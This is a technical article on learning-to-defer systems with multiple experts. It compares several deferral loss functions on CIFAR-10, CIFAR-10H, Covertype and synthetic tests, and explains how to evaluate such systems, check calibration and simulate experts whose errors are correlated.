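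| Asymmetric softmax | 83.1 | 68.0 | 89.0 | 47.0 | 89.2 |
| Softmax | 90.2 | 87.2 | 88.9 | 74.2 | 90.7 |
| 2025 single-stage loss | 10.5 | 10.5 | 11.6 | 4.5 | 35.1 |

On CIFAR-10, only the decoupled system beat a classifier working alone, and adding 24 redundant experts did not hurt its performance. It deferred about 4% of images, which improved its score by roughly a point. It could not have gained much more, because an expert who is right 70% of the time is useful only on images where the classifier is unsure. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether extra experts do damage, but a weak test of whether the system can find the right expert. The scores are probably a little too high, because they come from the validation images used to choose λ/J and the stopping point.

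With the asymmetric softmax, classifier accuracy fell by 15 points as the number of experts rose from 8 to 32, as one would expect from leakage when experts are right on the same images. The softmax loss instead deferred too often. With 8 experts, its classifier was right on 90.2% of images, but it deferred 47% of all images to experts with accuracies of 70% or less. PiCCE also deferred too often here and did worse than one-vs-all, whereas Liu and colleagues found it well ahead with large pools of experts. The ranking of these losses evidently depends on the experts and the training set-up.

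The CIFAR-10H results are limited evidence about human experts, because most of the annotator answers are in effect simulated. Each worker in the original data labelled only about 200 of the 10,000 images, and Montreuil and colleagues filled in the missing answers. A system that always deferred was right about 95% of the time, so the filled-in answers must depend on the true labels. The decoupled system led the best rival by 0.1 points with 5 or 10 annotators and by 0.5 with 20, while the standard deviation across draws of annotators was 0.3 to 0.5 points. Its advantage in coverage was clearer. With 20 annotators, its coverage was 53%, compared with 40% for PiCCE and 34% for one-vs-all.

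On Covertype, the decoupled system again beat the classifier trained alone, but only because its own classifier was better. That classifier was right on 94.1% of cases, 1.2 points more than the standalone version, perhaps because learning to predict the experts' mistakes helped the shared layers learn useful features. Deferral lowered the full system's accuracy to 93.4%. The system deferred 29% of cases, and on those the experts must have been about 2.4 points less accurate than the classifier. One likely cause is that the experts were trained on the same data later used to train the system when to defer to them, a problem described earlier for two-stage training.

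### The softmax head or the expert weight

The decoupled loss differs from one-vs-all in two ways. The classes share a softmax, and each expert term has a weight of λ/J instead of 1. No experiment in the appendices changes only one of these. The separate linear heads for classes and experts can together represent exactly the same functions as a single linear layer, so they are not a third difference.

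On CIFAR-10, the decoupled loss with λ/J = 1/2 and 32 experts gives the expert terms a total weight of 16, and its classifier reaches 90.8% accuracy. One-vs-all training with 8 experts gives them a total weight of 8, yet its classifier reaches only 87.5%. A lower expert weight therefore cannot fully explain the decoupled loss's higher accuracy, and the softmax head probably matters more. Training one-vs-all with its expert terms halved, and the decoupled loss with a weight of 1 on each expert term, would help settle this. A one-vs-all classifier trained with no experts would also show how much accuracy that design loses on its own.

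The CIFAR-10H test comes closer to isolating the effect of the softmax head. The image network was frozen, so each score had its own weights and the expert scores were fitted to the same two-class problems under both losses. The optimiser, AdamW, rescales its steps, which largely cancels a constant factor such as λ/J. This left the class heads as the only important difference, and they are probably why the decoupled system kept more cases. The stated setting is λ = 1/2, which gives each expert a weight of 0.1 with 5 annotators and 0.025 with 20. Unless λ is a misprint for λ/J, the loss performed well at weights far below the minimum of 1/4 that Montreuil and colleagues recommend based on their bound.

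Their explanation for the weakness of one-vs-all, that its largest class output can be too high, is less convincing. An inflated output would make the system keep cases it should defer, but one-vs-all kept fewer cases than the decoupled loss in all three benchmarks. On Covertype, its coverage was 44%, compared with 71% for the decoupled loss.

With 10 annotators on CIFAR-10H, the one-vs-all classifier's accuracy averaged 79.9%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Gradients from the experts' scores could not have caused this, because the class scores had their own weights. The choice of stopping point is a plausible cause. If the annotators are right 95% of the time, an early model that defers nearly every input can have the lowest validation error before its classifier has learned much. Some of the other low classifier accuracies on CIFAR-10H, such as the asymmetric softmax's 47.0%, may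 have the same cause.

### Why the 2025 loss deferred everything

Models trained with the single-stage loss of Mao and colleagues, which is one minus the total output on all correct options, deferred every case in all three benchmarks. The loss had slightly outperformed the softmax loss in their own 2025 tests.

Its gradient makes such a failure possible. If S is the total output on the correct options, the upward push on a correct option with output q is q · (1 − S). These pushes sum to S · (1 − S), which is at most 1/4 and approaches zero as S does. Under the softmax loss, a true class with almost no output still gets a push of nearly 1.

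Before the network can recognise anything, each class is right on 10% of CIFAR-10 images and the best expert on 70%, so the quickest way to lower the loss is to defer everything. Once nearly all the output is on the experts, a class with output 0.001 gets a gradient of at most 0.001, even on images where all the experts are wrong, so the classifier has almost no signal to learn from. This explains the result better than Montreuil and colleagues' account, which is that the small gradients prevent meaningful updates. The system moved to full deferral within the first few epochs, so it was clearly learning something.

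This shortcut would have worked much less well in the 2025 tests, where each expert was right on only 30% of the classes. Always asking one of them would have been wrong 70% of the time, so the classifier had to learn. No experiment varies only the overlap, and differences in training settings may also have contributed.

The collapse was only partial on Covertype. The system never used its classifier, but it had learned something about which expert to ask, since it reached 87.7% while the best single expert scored 84.8% on the validation data.

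## Testing a trained deferral system

Testing a deferral system requires held-out cases with true labels and every expert's answer to every case, including answers that the system would not have asked for. It also requires one extra training run, with the same network and no experts. Suppose a test on 1,000 cases gives these counts of correct answers:

| Cases | Number | System's own classifier | Network trained alone | Expert whom the system asks |
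|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the classifier | 700 | 644 | 665 | – |
| Sent to expert 1 | 200 | 146 | 158 | 160 |
| Sent to expert 2 | 100 | 70 | 77 | 85 |
| All | 1,000 | 860 | 900 | – |

The system gets 644 + 160 + 85 = 889 cases right, an accuracy of 88.9%. The network trained alone, which never defers, scores 90%, or 11 more cases. Training with the experts lowered the classifier's own accuracy on all cases to 86%, a loss of 40 correct cases, and deferral recovered only 29.

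This fault can't be detected from the system's accuracy of 88.9% and coverage of 70%. The classifier's 92% accuracy on the cases it keeps also looks good, but those cases are easier, and the network trained alone scores 95% on them. Keeping the deferral rule but replacing the classifier with that network would give 910 correct answers, 665 from the network and 245 from the experts. A second system could have the same accuracy and coverage but the opposite fault. Suppose its classifier is right on 655 of the 700 cases it keeps and would be right on 245 of the 300 it defers, but the experts are right on only 234 of those 300. That classifier is as good as the network trained alone, and the deferral rule needs fixing.

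Coverage can rise even when a system's error also rises. In one CIFAR-100 test by Liu and colleagues, with specialists whose areas overlapped, going from 4 to 20 experts raised the softmax system's error from 16.1% to 19.2% and its coverage from 64.5% to 69.3%. On ImageNet, the one-vs-all system's error rose by 21 points, while its coverage fell by less than 5 points.

The next comparison is with the best single expert, scored on all the test cases. It shows whether sending every case to that expert would work better than the system does. The expert should be chosen on validation data, because the highest score on the test data is partly luck. If 20 experts are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the highest scorer among them will get about 72.7% on 1,000 test cases.

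The accuracy of the best achievable choice among all the options is harder to measure, because η and α are unknown on real data. A common substitute is the share of cases on which at least one option is right. For the five Covertype experts of Montreuil and colleagues, this share was 94.6%, against 84.8% for the best single expert. It is an upper bound that often can't be reached, because it assumes a choice made with knowledge of the answers. If ten experts guess independently between two classes, at least one is right on 99.9% of cases, but no deferral rule can get more than 50% accuracy from them. The bound is most useful when it is low. If it is barely above the accuracy of the network trained alone, deferring to the experts can improve accuracy only slightly, whatever loss function is used.

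### Adding redundant copies

Knowing the right decision in advance helps explain why a system performs poorly. Montreuil and colleagues built four tests on artificial data with known η and α, and in three of them computed the excess deferral loss over the Bayes rule exactly. All four tests use linear models and average results over three to five runs.

The test for redundancy has 16 classes and up to 32 experts. On 65% of cases the label is pure chance given the input, while the best expert is right 99% of the time and the weakest 75%. On the rest, the class is almost certain and the experts are nearly always wrong. Whenever a weaker expert is right, all the stronger ones are too, so the extra experts never change the best decision. With 24 experts, the results were:

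| Loss | Excess deferral loss | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 0.0002 | 99.3% |
| PiCCE with softmax | 0.238 | 75.5% |
| One-vs-all | 0.294 | 69.9% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 0.304 | 68.8% |
| 2025 single-stage loss | 0.323 | 66.9% |
| Softmax | 0.348 | 64.6% |

Always asking the best expert would give 65.8%, so the softmax system had learned nothing useful about when to answer itself.

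Montreuil and colleagues attribute the failures to redundancy. The best of the other losses had an excess of 0.226 with 16 experts, 0.238 with 24 and 0.293 with 32. But 16 experts was the smallest pool they tested, and without a run on one or two experts, the test cannot separate the effect of redundancy from that of fitting many scores to only 900 training examples.

One can easily repeat this test on real data by training the system with the actual experts, then duplicating one expert's answers 4, 9 and 19 times and retraining each time. The copies don't change the best achievable accuracy, so any consistent drop comes from the training. With the decoupled loss, one should fix the weight per expert, λ/J, because otherwise the copies also change the weight on the original experts.

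### Planting a rare specialist

A system that never defers to a useful expert can lose very little accuracy if that expert is useful on few inputs. The second test has two classes and two experts, a generalist and a specialist. On a recognisable 15% of cases, the specialist is right 75% of the time, while the generalist and predicting the best class are each right 60% of the time. Both experts are right on 55% of these cases, only the specialist on 20%, only the generalist on 5%, and neither on 20%. On all other cases, predicting the best class is right 90% of the time and neither expert is worth asking.

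The ideal system keeps 85% of cases and sends the rest to the specialist. The last column shows how often each trained system asked the specialist within the special region:

| Loss | Excess deferral loss | Coverage | Specialist asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 0.003 | 84.9% | 99.3% |
| One-vs-all | 0.003 | 85.0% | 98.8% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 0.003 | 85.0% | 98.8% |
| 2025 single-stage loss | 0.026 | 100% | 0% |
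| PiCCE with softmax | 0.035 | 82.1% | 0% |
| Softmax | 0.324 | 12.8% | 100% |

Never deferring to the specialist lowers accuracy by only 0.15 · 0.15 ≈ 0.023, which is easy to miss in an overall score. PiCCE lost slightly more because it also sent the generalist about 3% of cases that it should have kept. The softmax system always deferred to the specialist when it should have, but it deferred 87% of all cases, so the selection rate should be reported with coverage.

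These results depend on the stopping rule as well as the loss. Montreuil and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest deferral loss on validation data. With the features they describe, a linear classifier at the minimum of the decoupled loss would be more than 75% confident on about three fifths of the special region, and would keep those cases instead of asking the specialist. The reported model probably comes from earlier in training, before it became that confident. At the minimum of the softmax loss, the same classifier would keep more than three quarters of all cases, so the reported coverage of 12.8% suggests a problem in training and is weak evidence against the loss itself. Anyone repeating the test should use the stopping rule of the real system.

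Readers can run this test on their own data by choosing a subgroup of 10% to 15% of cases that the network can recognise, such as images from one clinic, and adding an artificial expert. Within the subgroup, the artificial expert is right on 92% of the cases that the best real expert gets right and on half of the cases that the real expert gets wrong. It is poor everywhere else. If the real expert's accuracy in the subgroup is 60%, the artificial expert's is 75%, as in the original test. The artificial expert must also be more accurate in the subgroup than the network trained alone, because otherwise the system would be correct to ignore it.

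### Several acceptable experts of unequal quality

Some systems learn that an expert should answer but not which one, and the third test checks for this failure. It has ten classes and four experts. In 60% of cases, the label is random given the input, and one feature indicates which expert is best. That expert is right 93% of the time and the others 37%, and at least two experts are right in 88% of these cases. The classifier should answer in the other 40% of cases.

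| Loss | Excess deferral loss | Coverage | Best expert asked, when deferring in the 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 0.0008 | 39.7% | 100% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 0.064 | 33.0% | 100% |
| One-vs-all | 0.082 | 34.9% | 100% |
| PiCCE with softmax | 0.129 | 38.3% | 66.1% |
| Softmax | 0.151 | 24.1% | 100% |
| 2025 single-stage loss | 0.154 | 32.4% | 75.0% |

The softmax loss and the 2025 loss have almost the same excess for different reasons. The softmax system ranked the experts perfectly but deferred about 16% of cases that it should have kept. These cases had an average excess of about 0.95 and account for the whole 0.151. For the 2025 loss, deferring too often explains about 0.07 of the excess and asking the wrong expert about 0.08. PiCCE's excess comes almost entirely from asking the wrong expert.

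To run this check on real cases, an evaluator groups them by something that plausibly affects the experts' accuracy, such as topic, site or predicted class. The evaluator finds the most accurate expert in each group on validation data, then counts how often the system's deferrals in that group go to that expert on test data. It would be unfair to judge a deferral by which expert was right on a single case, because an expert with 37% accuracy will sometimes be right when one with 93% accuracy is wrong. If two experts are nearly equal in a group, deferring to either should count as correct.

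### Expert errors that disturb the class scores

The fourth test measures a cause instead of its effect on accuracy. It asks how strongly a change in the expert scores alters the gradient on the class scores. The measure is the size of a block of second derivatives, one for each pair of a class score and an expert score. Montreuil and colleagues trained the asymmetric softmax with one expert who was right and 0 to 16 others who were always wrong:

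| Experts | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the block | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

The size grows roughly with the square root of the number of experts. It is zero by construction for the decoupled loss, so there was nothing to measure. It is also zero for the one-vs-all loss, but classifiers trained with that loss still got worse on CIFAR-10 as experts were added, so a zero does not show that a classifier will avoid this problem.

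Worst-case formulas can overstate the curvature found in trained models, meaning how quickly the gradient changes with the scores. For the softmax loss, the largest curvature on a single example can in theory reach 16.5 when 32 experts are right. In trained models, it rose only from 0.82 with one expert to 1.12 with 32, and the average gradient hardly changed.

For a real network, a retraining test is more informative than second derivatives. The tester records which experts were right on each training case, shuffles these records among the cases while keeping each record whole, and retrains the system. The experts keep their average accuracies and are right together as often as before, but their successes are no longer related to the input. The true class probabilities do not change, so the classifier should still match the network trained alone. If it is clearly worse, the expert terms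 are interfering with it.

### Calibration, expert by expert

If people will see the system's estimates of expert accuracy, or if fees will be compared with those estimates, each expert needs a separate expected calibration error (ECE), because an average over the pool can hide a large overestimate for one expert. Verma and colleagues tracked their guessing expert separately for this reason, since any overestimate would make a guesser look better than chance to the user. With the softmax loss, one should also count the estimates above 1 before capping them. With PiCCE, the calibration check makes sense only for the top expert.

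Even perfect estimates will show some ECE on a small test set. With 1,000 cases in ten equal bins and an expert who is right about 70% of the time, this baseline is about 3.7%. With 10,000 cases, it is about 1.2%. Simulating right and wrong answers from a system's stated probabilities and computing their ECE gives the baseline for that system. Only an ECE well above the baseline is a sign of poor calibration.

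Calibration over all cases is also weak evidence of calibration on the cases that the system defers. Suppose every expert's true accuracy is 0.7 and each estimate is independently 0.6 or 0.8, with equal chance. The estimates average 0.7, but the system defers to the expert with the highest estimate. With two experts, the chosen expert's estimate averages 0.75, and with twenty it averages almost exactly 0.8. So one should compare stated and observed accuracy again on the deferred cases alone, because choosing the highest estimate favors overestimates.

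### Repeated runs and chance

The 11-case loss in the worked example could be due to chance. Suppose the system is right and the network trained alone is wrong on 40 cases, and the reverse is true on 51. If the two were equally good, the difference would have a standard deviation of about √91 ≈ 9.5, so a gap of 11 is only slightly more than one standard deviation. The comparison between the two classifiers is more sensitive. If exactly one of them is right on 100 cases, 30 for one and 70 for the other, the gap of 40 is four standard deviations.

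Results can vary between training runs, and system accuracy can hide this variation. When Montreuil and colleagues trained the asymmetric softmax on CIFAR-10H with 20 annotators, the standard deviation over five runs was half a point for system accuracy but 43.5 points for the classifier's accuracy. Some runs produced a sound classifier and others a nearly useless one, but system accuracy barely changed because the system deferred nearly every case to an annotator. Five runs are a sensible minimum, and it is better to list the classifier's accuracy for each run than to give only the mean.

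### What simulated experts leave out

Few public datasets have answers from several experts on every case, so most researchers simulate experts by adding errors to the true labels. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) points out that the skill of these simulated experts usually depends on a single feature, such as the class, or is the same for every case. Real people make more mistakes on difficult cases. This matters because a system defers the cases it finds difficult. In the worked example, the system's own classifier would get 216 of the 300 deferred cases right. A simulated expert with a flat accuracy of 80% would get 240 right. A real expert who is right 80% of the time overall, but only 65% of the time on these harder cases, would get 195 right, so deferral would lower the system's accuracy.

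Using a trained model as a stand-in for a person has a different drawback. According to *FiFAR* (2023), which presents a fraud-detection dataset for deferral research, such a model may agree with the classifier far more than a person would, because the two models use similar algorithms and features. Both papers instead make the simulated expert's chance of error depend on the features of each case.

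Simulated experts also tend to err independently. Liu and colleagues describe independence given the true label as a common assumption in earlier multi-expert work, and *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) notes that it may fail because experts can influence each other. Measurements suggest that it usually fails. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had people and neural networks classify 4,800 noisy images. They estimated that, given the true label, the underlying confidence scores had correlations of about 0.7 between two people, 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks, and 0.4 between a person and a network. For language models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard's data and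 60% on another's. More accurate models agreed more, which is a drawback for a pool of strong models.

One can measure this dependence between experts and build it into a simulation. Error consistency compares how often two experts are right or wrong together with how often they would be if they were independent:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

κ is 0 for independent experts and 1 for two who are always right or wrong together. Suppose two experts are each right 70% of the time. If they are independent, they are both wrong on 9% of cases, but at κ = 0.5 they are both wrong on 19.5%. The share of cases on which at least one is right falls from 91% to 80.5%, so a simulation with independent experts can greatly overstate how often someone in the pool is right.

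In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) simulate two equally accurate experts with a chosen κ. The second expert copies the first one's right or wrong result with probability κ and otherwise draws a fresh result at the same accuracy. They warn that estimates of κ are noisy, with a 95% confidence interval about 0.2 wide even with 400 shared cases. κ also cannot be high when the two experts' accuracies are very different.

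Copying at random is not enough if the experts find the same cases difficult. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard, and two experts are each right on 95% of the easy cases and 45% of the hard ones, with independent errors within each group. Overall, κ is about 0.30, although neither expert copies the other. A deferral system that can recognise the hard cases should treat them differently, so a realistic simulation first makes each expert's accuracy depend on difficulty, then uses copying only for the dependence that remains within each difficulty level.
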